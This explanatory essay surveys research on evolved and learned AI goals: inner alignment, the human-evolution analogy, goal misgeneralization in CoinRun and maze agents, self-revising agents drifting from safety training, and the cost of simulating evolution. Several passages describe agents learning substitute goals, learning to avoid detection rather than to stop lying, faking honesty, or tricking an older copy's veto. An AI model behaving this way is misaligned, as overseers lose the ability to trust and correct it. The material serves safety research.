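In World 3, frozen controllers were useless after the sensor change while evolving ones recovered, which is a reason to leave evolution running. But the same process would replace a safe habit as readily as an outdated one if dropping it helped controllers last longer. Shkolnikov says the experiment implies this erosion of alignment but doesn't demonstrate it, and recommends keeping permissions and hard limits outside the part that adapts. For the water robot, a separate controller that mutation can't change could enforce a speed limit near people.

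*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that language-model agents that revise themselves, without a population, can also drift away from their original safety training, and suggests that this training is often shallow and easily worn down. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists accumulated memories, corrupted tools, degraded workflows and changes to the model's weights as possible causes. Comparing an agent before and after it revises itself doesn't prove that the revision caused a failure, because some failures happen by chance. *SEABench* (2026) was designed to trace individual failures to the revisions that caused them.

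The equivalent for a robot fleet is to keep a frozen copy of the version that passed and give it every later test alongside its descendants. If only the descendants fail, evolution has changed the robots, but if the frozen copy fails too, the world has changed or the test is harder. The inspectors also need new test situations each time, and records from ordinary use to compare with the test results. If they just remove the robots that fail a fixed test and breed from the rest, they will repeat Ofria's first experiment.

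## Why the evolved goal can differ from the selection criterion

A water robot that seeks tables can pass any number of selection tests if thirsty people always sit at tables. Some AI safety researchers think selection normally produces mismatches like this, and their main example is our own species. Their argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured inclusive fitness, the spread of one's genes, including through relatives.
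2. Humans don't pursue inclusive fitness as a goal. Many use contraception, for example, knowing that they will have fewer descendants.
3. Building an AI resembles evolution in the relevant way.
4. So a capable AI will pursue something other than what its makers selected it for.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish a system's purpose from its goal. A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in, but it doesn't search for ways to do that. A human brain does search through possible plans, and it picks those that score well by an internal standard other than the number of gene copies. They call the problem of making the internal standard match the selection criterion "inner alignment". By their definition, Shkolnikov's twenty-number controllers are closer to bottle caps than to brains, so the argument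 applies mainly to evolved agents that plan.

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they don't expect the comparison with evolution to survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch is possible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely on it much more heavily. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that the link between human goals and fitness survived farming, but that a burst of new technology, including contraception, later broke it too fast for selection to respond. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gives the example of our enjoyment of sweet and fatty food, which led our ancestors to eat well but led to products like Oreos once people could manufacture food. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, sums up the central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book,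 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: knowing that a mind came from natural selection, or from training on data, tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances.

### Does natural selection have one target?

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala disputes the first step with the example of a breeder who selects moths for light colour. One gene controls the colour. Of 100 moths, 36 have two light variants of the gene, 48 have one light and one dark, and 16 have two dark. The breeder keeps every moth that looks light enough: all of those with two light variants, 75% of the mixed ones, and half of those with two dark variants.

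If each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene, each light variant in the original population leaves 45 copies on average and each dark one leaves 32.5, so the light variant's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. But the breeder was selecting for lightness, and the two fitness figures only measure how strong that selection was.

In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Dark peppered moths replaced light ones in England when factories blackened the cities, and light ones returned when the air cleared. Sotala concludes that we should expect evolved minds to pursue the particular things selection favoured, such as looking after children, which people mostly still do. An AI selected for one constant thing might pursue it even more reliably.

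An evolved robot has one constant target because its designer writes down a fitness function, so the first step of the argument is more accurate for robots than for humans. Sotala's optimistic conclusion is less secure, because a robot selected where thirsty people always sit at tables could keep seeking tables even when thirsty people are elsewhere.

### Are humans an evolutionary success?

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that humans are a great success by evolution's own measure, the number of copies of a species' genes. If a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. In Cannell's view, critics who point to condoms focus on a detail of the design and ignore the result. If intelligence usually broke the link with reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier species that became intelligent and stopped having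 children, but we have found none.

One objection is that selection favours genes that become more common than their rivals, not large populations as such, so a gene can spread even if the species suffers. Suppose carriers of a gene always have 10% more surviving offspring than non-carriers, but everyone has fewer as the gene spreads. Non-carriers average 1.05 surviving offspring when the gene is rare and 0.85 when nearly everyone carries it. The gene still takes over, and carriers then average only 0.935, so the population shrinks by 6.5% per generation. Cannell replies that selection between larger groups produces defences against such genes, and that humans have done well on any reasonable measure.

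Humans seem to have succeeded at spreading their genes so far, but that doesn't mean spreading genes is their goal. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) asks whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as efficiently as possible. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept. Most parents also wouldn't stop loving their children if the children no longer had genomes.

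In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight argues that people still care a great deal about the things that used to lead to reproduction, such as food, safety, status, sex and looking after children. Dynomight's guesses at how strongly modern people pursue seven of these average 8.2 out of 10. But hardly anyone pursues reproductive fitness itself. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would devote his life to donating sperm, yet few men envy the Dutch donor who may have about 1,000 children.

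Contraception is a weaker example than it looks. Sotala points out that people limited their families long before modern methods, including by infanticide, and that foragers have generally had smaller families than farmers, for whom children are more useful. The wish for children has always competed with other wishes. This history makes the modern break between behavior and fitness less sudden than Yudkowsky suggests, but it also supports the claim that fitness was never the goal.

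So the second step of the argument holds, though the mismatch hasn't been a disaster for human genes so far. But if humans can reproduce this successfully for this long while pursuing other goals, a robot's high score is poor evidence that it has the right goal. Selection may eventually correct the human mismatch, because people who want more children leave more descendants. A designer can correct robots this way only by continuing to select, and only after some robots have failed.

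### Does training an AI resemble evolution?

The third step draws the most serious objections. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that evolution selected the machinery for learning rather than training human minds directly, and each brain then learned from scratch. In a 20-year generation, evolution makes one update, while a brain makes about 1.2 billion at a conservative estimate of two per second.

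Pope argues that a modern person is a fresh training run, with much the same learning machinery as our distant ancestors but a different environment, so a different result is unsurprising. Pope therefore rejects the usual description of the human case as a mind trained on the savanna that went wrong when it met the modern world, since nobody alive today grew up among those ancestors. In contrast, engineers who use gradient training usually train one network and then expose that same network to new situations.

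Pope says that a developer who wanted to repeat evolution's failure would have to do three things:

- Build an inner learner whose own training signal doesn't mention what people want.
- Give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process.
- Let it run without any supervision from the outer process.

Steve Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). Byrnes prefers a comparison in which engineers take the place of evolution, and the code they write corresponds to the human genome, training to a lifetime of learning, and the trained model to an adult.

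Byrnes expects engineers to keep designing learning algorithms themselves because automated search is best at finding algorithms that are complicated but need little compute to run, such as an image classifier. Learning algorithms instead rest on a few general principles, and running one can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, so testing millions of variants would take far too much compute. Inventors of flying machines likewise studied birds and aerodynamics instead of using an evolutionary process to design aircraft. Byrnes leaves open whether engineers' designs will be safer, and expects serious inner alignment problems either way.

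### Evolved learners fit the comparison by construction

These replies defend gradient training, but they don't defend the methods that evolve a learner. If a designer evolves agents in an outer loop and lets each one learn in an inner loop, the resemblance to human evolution is deliberate. Singh and colleagues' search for a reward in the world of boxes comes close to meeting all three of Pope's conditions:

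| Condition | Human evolution | Evolved reward in the boxes experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The inner reward differs from the outer aim | Brains reward food and sex, not gene copies | The reward pays for opening boxes, while fitness counts only eating |
| The inner loop does far more updating | About a billion brain updates per generation | Up to 10,000 steps of learning for each lifetime's fitness score |
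| The outer loop doesn't step in during learning | Selection acts only through survival and reproduction | The search scores the agent only when its life is over |

Pope compares building an AI this way to fitting a car with landmines for hubcaps. Pope's reply to the human-evolution argument is therefore no reassurance about evolved robots.

The resemblance is a matter of degree. Singh and colleagues evolved only a short, readable table of rewards and wrote the learning algorithm themselves. Byrnes doesn't count tuning a few readable settings as evolution in the relevant sense. The concern is much greater if the search produces both the learning rule and a large reward network, because the designer may then understand neither. Luo and colleagues' robots fit the comparison less well because they learned from the same score that selection used.

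Agents that don't learn, such as those in the Khepera maze, have no inner loop. Evolution with small mutations then behaves much like gradient descent, so experiments on gradient-trained agents are a better guide than human history.

Pope's point about fresh training runs also means that a designer of evolved learners has to predict how the same genotype will develop in each new robot's surroundings. Suppose selection has settled on rewards for holding a full cup, for handing it over and for hearing "thank you". In a nursing home where few residents can speak, a new robot never hears the words, so it learns only from the rewards involving the cup. Observing a robot with the same genotype that grew up in a talkative family would not reveal this problem. If, as Turner argues, a genotype can't refer directly to a learned concept like welfare, the rewards have to rely on stand-ins like these.

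### Gradient-trained agents learn substitute goals too

Even if human evolution is no guide to gradient training, gradient training could still have the same problem. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on parables and analogies, and *The Evolution Argument Sucks* says that direct evidence about how trained AIs behave in new situations should now count for more. That evidence includes several clear cases of substitute goals.

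*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the CoinRun experiment, in which agents ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. It also describes a maze game in which the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile.

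The researchers then reversed the numbers so that there were more keys than chests. The agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes they spent the rest of the game trying to pick up the pictures of keys in their own inventory display. The agents had learned to treat a means as an end, and Langosco and colleagues note that humans did the same with food and love. The researchers expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the real goal or that they achieve more often, and agents find keys more often than they open chests.

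A substitute can be hard to predict. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour counted for more than shape. In the later experiments of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, shape usually counted for more. Both teams used the same training algorithm and similar networks, so a designer can't assume that agents will always favour one type of feature.

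All these agents had a correct reward and no evolutionary outer loop, so substitute goals don't depend on the peculiarities of evolution that Pope describes. But the games are simple, and the experimenters arranged the training so that the substitute would work. The experiments show that gradient training can produce substitute goals, but not how often it does in systems built for real use.

### What a designer can do that evolution couldn't

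Unlike natural evolution, a designer can inspect an agent's internal workings, start again with a different environment and choose what to select for. This is the best reason to hope for a better result.

#### Inspect the agent

The CoinRun agent had an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated how much reward each situation would lead to. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin and some without. The critic gave high values to images from near the end of a level, and the coin made no noticeable difference. Running this check before release would have revealed a problem.

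The experimenters then made the wall at the end of the level passable. The critic gave its highest value to standing just in front of the wall, but the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall. An evolved agent with a separate evaluation network, like Ackley and Littman's, could have the same problem, so a designer might not be able to predict what the agent will do by reading that network.

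#### Change the environment

Small changes in training sometimes correct the learned goal. Randomly placing the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it. But when Langosco and colleagues placed cheese within a region in the corner of a maze, agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

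When a designer doesn't know what the substitute will be, a program can pick the training environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, as it did for the mouse and the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a guarantee for the ideal version of this method. If training brings the agent within a small margin of the best worst-case result any agent could guarantee, the agent stays within that margin of the best possible score in every mixture of the allowed environments.

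The method falls short of the ideal in practice, partly because the program has to estimate the best possible score. In a version of the keys-and-chests game, the most flexible program's estimates were so poor that ordinary training did better. The method is also limited to environments it can reach. When the program could edit mazes to separate the cheese from the substitute, it prevented the failure even though no original training maze separated them.

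#### Select on more than one criterion

A table-seeking robot can score well on average even if it fails in the few buildings where thirsty people sit away from tables. A designer can add a second score for those buildings alone and reject any robot that fails on either score, so the table-seeking robot has no descendants. This works only for differences the designer has thought of or found by searching.

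#### Rerun the search and predict the result

Humans evolved only once, so nobody knows how different we might have been, but a designer can run the same search with different random numbers and compare the results. This reveals goals that arose by luck. It doesn't expose an unintended goal that the training reliably favours, because that goal will tend to appear in every run. The failures that Langosco and colleagues found, for example, appeared consistently across several runs.

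A substitute may also be predictable before training. The method in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* gives each colour and shape a value and adds the two to get an object's value. Simulated training raises the values of the current target's colour and shape until their total reaches a fixed level.

If that level is 1 and both features gain value equally fast, training on a blue cross gives 0.5 to blue and 0.5 to the cross shape. If the target then changes to a red cross, the shape already supplies half of the required value, so training adds only 0.25 to red and another 0.25 to the shape. The agent then values a red cross at 1 and a blue cross at 1.25, so it prefers its old target to its new one.

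The full method lets some features gain value faster than others. It described the choices of 298 agents well using 57 fitted parameters, and a version fitted only to agents trained on one target also predicted the choices of agents trained on two. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order mattered less than the example suggests.

The example still shows why switching to a better fitness function late in a search may not remove an earlier goal. Once the robots meet the new standard, selection does little to remove whatever they valued before. A designer, unlike natural evolution, can correct the criterion and start the search again, which is probably better than switching late.

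### Genes, brains and the case for optimism

The history of animals also gives some reason to hope that people could get a very capable AI to act in ways that serve their goals, even if it is faster and more complex than they are. Genes are far slower and simpler than the brains they build, yet for more than 500 million years, brains have mostly behaved in ways that spread the genes.

Animals evolved many separate drives rather than a way to calculate their fitness. Each drive responds to something the animal can sense, such as food, predators or signs of a healthy mate. An animal can't learn to choose a good mate by counting its grandchildren, because the result comes far too late, and many invertebrates die before they see their young. For the water robot, this suggests evolving several limited rewards, perhaps for drinks delivered, quiet near sleepers and gentle contact, instead of one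 reward that has to cover everything.

Animals alive today descend from those whose drives worked, so the comparison leaves out the vast numbers that died without offspring because theirs didn't. A designer can accept that many failures in a simulation but not in people's homes. It is also worrying that humans, who have the most capable of these brains, invented contraception even though evolution selected their ancestors for reproducing.

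Another reason for optimism is that the only process known to have produced human values did so through this mismatch. If people cared only about copying their genes, nobody would love music or value friendship for its own sake. A similar mismatch in machines might also produce values we would admire.

We judge the values evolution gave us by those same values, so our approval is weak evidence that the outcome was good. Someone who evolves a robot wants it to pursue the selection criterion, which humans did not adopt as their own goal. A second run of evolution could produce creatures just as attached to their own values, with no interest in ours. Soares argues that an AI that cared about human good only as much as we care about fitness would find substitutes for it, as people use condoms to have sex without reproducing. Some people reply that kindness and fairness may be easier to reproduce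 than our other values, because any small mind that needs the trust of others around it faces similar pressures, but Soares calls this wishful thinking.

A toy experiment could test part of this disagreement. Researchers could evolve two populations separately under the same fitness function, then use each population's evolved rewards to score the world the other has made. If the scores are low even though the populations shared a fitness function, it would be optimistic to expect another evolved population to like the world humans have made.

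## Deciding whether simulating evolution is worth the cost

The cost of an outer loop is a simple product:

cost = agents per generation × generations × cost of one lifetime

The first two factors give the number of lifetimes, usually between a few thousand and a few million. The computation needed to simulate one lifetime varies far more and mostly determines what a designer can feasibly run.

### From a small controller to a large model

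One run of Shkolnikov's dish simulation had 2,048 lines of descent with 100 lifetimes each, or 204,800 lifetimes in total. If a lifetime lasts 1,000 steps and each step takes 1,000 arithmetic operations, the run takes about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations, which a laptop can do in a few seconds.

Gupta and colleagues trained about 4,000 simulated bodies for 5 million steps each, or 20 billion steps in total. If simulating and learning from one step takes 10 million operations, the whole search takes 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. A thousand processor cores, each handling 1,000 steps per second, would finish in about five and a half hours.

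For a large model that learns from scratch, one lifetime is a full training run. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* puts the training of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, at 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The compute available for training has grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). At that rate, a large run four years after PaLM would take about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A modest search, with 100 agents in each of 1,000 generations, would need 100,000 such runs. Byrnes puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $40 million. At that price, the search would cost $4 trillion.

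| Search | Lifetimes | Operations per lifetime | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller with 20 numbers | 200,000 | 10<sup>6</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Simulated robots trained by reinforcement learning | 4,000 | 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Evolution strategy adjusting a pretrained model | 15,000 | 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Large model trained from scratch in every lifetime | 100,000 | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>31</sup> |

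The row for the evolution strategy is based on 500 steps with 30 noisy copies of a model with 8 billion weights, where each copy writes 1,000 words or word pieces on each of 200 puzzles. This takes less than a millionth of the computation of one large training run because the copies only answer questions. They start with what the model learned from gradient training and learn nothing further themselves.

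### What it would take to rerun biological evolution

The best-known estimate comes from a 2020 draft report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that tried to forecast when very powerful AI would arrive. One of its reference points, the "evolution anchor", is all the computing nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one performed roughly 10<sup>4</sup> operations per second, about as many as a nematode worm. Over 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, that comes to 10<sup>41</sup> operations, more than two billion times as many as the most compute-intensive search in the table.

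Cotra treated this figure as an upper bound and gave it only 10% of the weight in the forecast. If training compute kept growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, a single project could use that much in about 26 years. But part of that growth comes from companies spending more each year, and spending can't keep multiplying for decades.

The estimate covers only the computation done by neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that the agents also need a complex environment, and that simulating it could add many orders of magnitude to the estimate. A commenter on Sempere's essay replies that the agents might play fairly simple games for a very long time, in which case the environment need not account for most of the computation.

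Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to find a ceiling from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. They converted that energy into operations at the efficiency of the human brain and, separately, of the whole human body. Most living things process information less efficiently than people do, so both results should be too high. Ahuja and Schmidt also collected other people's estimates, which vary enormously:

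| What the estimate counts | Operations |
|---|---|
| Sunlight, converted at the human body's efficiency | 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> |
| Sunlight, converted at the human brain's efficiency | 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> |
| All computing by neurons (Cotra) | 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Sunlight, converted at the theoretical limit of efficiency | 10<sup>45</sup> |
| A simulation of the whole Earth, molecule by molecule | 10<sup>60</sup> |

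The two lowest figures limit how much brain-like computing evolution could have done, but not how much computing it would take to simulate rivers and weather. This is because a computer may need far more operations to simulate a joule's worth of moving water than a brain performs with a joule.

All of these figures could also be too low because Earth may have been lucky. Only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone on it to make the estimate, so a typical rerun of evolution might take much longer. One critic in Ahuja and Schmidt's collection thinks correcting for this could multiply the figures by up to a million.

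Researchers who want to evolve an agent's drives don't have to evolve its learning algorithm or body plan, because they can write those themselves. Singh and colleagues' search for a reward function in the world of boxes used 10.8 million lifetimes, which was feasible because each lifetime was 10,000 steps on a six-by-six grid. So the useful question is how capable an agent has to be before its drives are worth studying.

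### Byrnes's case against simulating evolution

Byrnes thinks the answer is "very capable", and argues as follows:

1. One lifetime of a sufficiently intelligent agent is like a serious training run today. It might take weeks, months or longer.
2. A lab can run the agents in one generation side by side, but each generation has to wait for the results of the one before. Thousands of generations are therefore impractical.
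3. By the time anyone can run even one such lifetime, superhuman AI will already exist or be very close. The simulation would be a pure cost of safety, and it would finish too late to help.
4. One simulation may not be enough. If the designers have to change the set-up and start again several times, years of work become decades.

At a month per lifetime, 1,000 generations take 83 years, however many computers the lab owns. At a week per lifetime they take 19.

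The point about timing also looks strong. Cotra also uses as a reference point the computation a human brain does from birth to age 32, about 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The estimated 2026 training run uses more than a third as much. Cotra thought 10<sup>27</sup> was probably too low for training a transformative AI and raised the median to 10<sup>28</sup>, but a few years' growth in training compute could reach even that.

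An evolved agent would also be harder to understand. Byrnes points out that people write today's learning algorithms and can read them, and that automated search sets at most a few hundred bits of them, such as the learning rate. People would lose that advantage if a search produced both the learning algorithm and the drives.

Byrnes expects some use of search. Human drives vary in strength from person to person, and an extreme setting of almost any drive causes serious psychological problems. Nobody could calculate the right settings in advance, so programmers may well use an outer-loop search to tune them. But if every reward function in a space of a hundred adjustable numbers leads to dangerous behaviour, a better way of searching that space doesn't help. The tests that guide the search can also be misleading, for example if the agents learn compassion for one another but indifference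 to people.

### Whether simple agents are enough

In reply, the proposal to evolve a parent's caring drive argues that mistakes matter much less in an agent that exists only for study, and that a few failures would even help show where caring breaks down. Byrnes agrees that studying evolved agents is better than releasing them.

Both accept that the plan is a dead end if an interesting caring drive appears only in agents close to human ability. The author thinks it could appear in agents around the current level. The author also admits that the work is meant for a world in which regulation slows the race to build powerful AI, since otherwise there would be no time to use the results.

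DeepMind's apple-gathering agents, which evolved to value each other's earnings, partly support the author. But the game gave them those figures directly, and an agent that has to work out how another is doing needs learned concepts of other minds. The simulations that need the least compute therefore probably leave out the mechanism that most needs explaining.

The wide range between toy agents and giant models is mostly unexplored. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model and the most advanced of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. For the price of one large training run in 2026, a lab could pay for about 4,000 agent lifetimes that each use that much computation, as many lifetimes as Gupta and colleagues used to evolve simulated bodies. Ten generations of one week each would take ten weeks. An embodied agent would also need a simulated world, and few safety researchers have that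 kind of budget, but the cost alone doesn't rule the experiment out.

### Clune's case for algorithms that generate AI

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) argues for a much larger role for outer loops. Most researchers try to build general AI by hand, inventing one component at a time and hoping that someone will eventually combine dozens or hundreds of them. Clune instead proposes an "AI-generating algorithm" that learns as much as possible by itself. It would have to learn the network's structure, the learning algorithm, and the environments in which agents learn. Clune considers the environments the hardest and least studied of the three.

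Two arguments support the proposal. The first is that learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-made ones. In computer vision, for example, researchers spent decades designing detectors for edges and textures before networks learned better ones from data. The second is that Darwinian evolution, a very simple algorithm, has already produced general intelligence, so the approach can work. Clune names compute as the main drawback but expects that researchers can capture what mattered about natural evolution with a small fraction of the computation. Gradient methods could also run the outer loop in place of evolution.

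Clune thought, with high uncertainty, that this path was somewhat more likely than hand-building to produce general AI first. Byrnes counters that if that were so, projects built mainly on outer-loop search would by now be producing more than their share of the most impressive results, and they aren't. Since 2020, progress has come mostly from training larger models with algorithms that people wrote and improved, which fits Byrnes's expectation better.

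Clune acknowledges that designers have less control over the values of an agent that an algorithm generates than over those of one they build piece by piece. The fastest method might also be the most dangerous. If fierce competition speeds up the search, it could also favour violence, jealousy and deception, and some organisations would use it anyway. The resulting agent would probably be a very large black box, though Clune adds that even today's hand-built networks are so hard to interpret that the difference may not matter.

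The arithmetic also leaves out the possibility that simulated agents suffer. Clune notes that animals suffered enormously on the way to human intelligence, and asks whether it would be ethical to run an algorithm that repeats this in virtual agents. This isn't a concern for a controller with twenty numbers, but it becomes more serious as agents become more realistic, and a simulation of parents and babies in which food runs short is useful only if its agents are realistic.

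### Guided search and faster progress

Language models can greatly reduce the number of lifetimes that must be simulated. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, whereas Eureka tested 80 per search and REvolve 112, because a language model proposed sensible candidates. If each lifetime took a month, 80 lifetimes in five rounds would take five months. If each cost as much as training GPT-4, the total would be $3.2 billion, which is expensive but no longer absurd.

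Guided search largely answers Byrnes's complaint about thousands of generations, but not the one about the options. A language model can write a sensible reward for running because people know what running looks like, and the search can measure speed. Nobody has written a reward function known to produce care for people, and a fitness score for care has to distinguish care from good behaviour under observation.

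Faster AI progress makes the timing worse for simulating evolution. Astral Codex Ten finds that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, has grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, while Cotra's assumptions implied about 3.6. At that rate, a lab that can afford only one lifetime of a given agent could afford 1,000 of them about three years later. But it could also spend the same money on a single agent trained with 1,000 times as much effective compute, and its competitors probably would. When one analyst put the measured growth rates into an updated version of Cotra's model, the forecast for human-level AI moved to 2030.

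A lab could avoid this only by evolving drives in agents much less capable than the best available at the time, or by agreeing with its competitors to wait. Better AI would also help design and run the simulation, but labs could use the same help to make agents more capable.

### Writing social drives into the reward

The main alternative to simulating evolution is to work out how human social drives operate and write something similar into an agent's reward function. Byrnes calls this the "social-instinct" path in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*. The other path is "controlled AGI", in which programmers try to manipulate the AI's goals more or less directly.

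In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes complains that researchers neglect the question of what the reward should be. A 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning might spend a few paragraphs on it and the rest on how to maximise the reward. Yet if the sign of the reward were reversed, an agent that would have become expert at winning a board game would instead become expert at losing it.

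A designer who wants to discourage lying can punish an agent only for the lies that somebody detects. In practice, this is the same reward function as punishing the agent for getting caught, and Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn to avoid detection.

Human drives seem to avoid this trap partly because thoughts can trigger them. Someone who believes that a distant friend is suffering feels bad at once, even though nobody is watching. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes two such drives that Byrnes would like to copy:

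- Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering.
- Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that people one admires think well of one. It can develop into pride in being honest or helpful, even in private.

Byrnes would leave out the versions of these drives aimed at enemies, which make people enjoy an enemy's pain or want to pick a fight. The two remaining drives, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, have to balance each other. An agent with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval Reward should counteract this, because a person who takes pride in respecting others' wishes wouldn't do it.

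Building drives for sympathy and approval has three requirements. First, the agent needs concepts of human emotions that the reward code can locate. Programmers could, for example, find these concepts inside the network after it has watched many hours of video. Second, the agent has to apply the concepts when it meets or thinks about people, which simple detectors for faces and voices could encourage. Third, the concepts have to trigger the reward. Videos of people could make this happen for sympathy, but approval requires live conversations in which people react to the agent itself. Designers could choose whose approval counts.

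In *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) also want to build on human evaluation, but they start from the bodily states that underlie it. They argue that nobody can recover what people value from behaviour alone, because behaviour depends on both values and beliefs. A racing heart, for instance, can seem like attraction or the effect of exercise, depending on what the person believes caused it. An aligned agent would therefore have to model how people's feelings arise from the state of their bodies.

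They suggest that feelings began as a way of steering, like a worm following a scent. In their model, the worm's reward signal r is the rate of change of the logarithm of the scent's density γ at its position z:

r(t) ≈ d/dt log γ(z(t))

The logarithm makes the signal relative, so going from 1 unit to 2 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. Signals from inside the body set how much each scent matters at the moment. *C. elegans* was chosen because it doesn't learn to predict rewards over time, so its movements reflect what it senses now. The worm is a sensible place to start, but its hunger is very different from a person's wish for company.

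### What remains unsolved

Byrnes's notes discuss several ways that copying human drives could fail. One is that the agent may care about the wrong things. People readily feel sympathy for teddy bears and can learn to feel none for a group they despise. An agent might similarly ignore people, or use resources on dolls that it could have used to help people.

The agent's good behaviour may also depend on the risk of getting caught. People are often honest partly because they can imagine the shame of exposure, and a much more powerful agent could be certain of never facing it. Byrnes argues both sides and concludes that pride can survive such an imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions. One difficulty is that seeming honest is easier to learn than honesty, since people react to how the agent comes across. Byrnes tentatively suggests making confusion unpleasant and understanding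 pleasant, in the hope that the agent comes to take pride in finding and sharing the truth, as some people do.

The right balance between the drives is also uncertain. Sympathy has no effect if it is too weak and overwhelms everything else if it is too strong. There should be a useful range in between, but nobody knows where it is. An agent that keeps learning may also drift, so a designer can't be sure that an agent who means well today still will in six months. Giving an old copy of the agent a veto over the new one might help, unless the new one learns to trick it.

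Byrnes offers this as a plan that might work in a scenario where disaster is the more likely outcome. It is more practical than a full simulation because people would write the drives themselves, and an outer loop would have to find only a few drive strengths. That could take dozens of lifetimes instead of many thousands.

### Human drives as a questionable model

Copying or re-evolving human drives makes sense only if those drives are worth having. Natural selection produced them because they helped our ancestors reproduce, but that doesn't guarantee that they are good.

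Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the worry with a thought experiment. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have good reason to hold it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection plays the role of the pill, and we aren't justified in holding our values because selection shaped them without tracking moral truth.

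Some versions of the argument apply to all moral values. If one of these is right, nobody knows what to align an AI with. Choosing a more abstract target, such as "whatever is truly good", doesn't help, because that choice also relies on our judgement. Dale and Saad consider these versions the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject one argument than to give up most of what we believe. Some philosophers also hold that moral facts depend on our attitudes. If so, the history of those attitudes doesn't discredit them in the same way.

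Narrower versions are harder to dismiss. Philosophers have used them against the desire for revenge, selfishness and our preference for our own species. A designer can respond by leaving out the suspect drive, as Byrnes does with the pleasure people take in an enemy's pain. But Byrnes also leans towards an AI that cares specifically about people and treats animals well only as far as people want it to, which is the kind of preference for our own species that philosophers have challenged. Similar doubts apply to how humans should weigh their own interests against those of AIs.

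A drive is easier to leave out when it is a separate piece of code. In an evolved agent, compassion and spite might share a circuit, as Byrnes thinks they do in people, so removing one could damage the other. Either way, the designer has to decide which drives to keep, and natural selection also shaped the judgements they use to decide.

Dale and Saad point out that a capable AI could encounter debunking arguments and revise its values in response, whether or not the arguments are sound. They favour a "parliamentary" approach, in which several moral views share influence over what the AI does, so that one mistaken view matters less. People would still have to decide which views to include.
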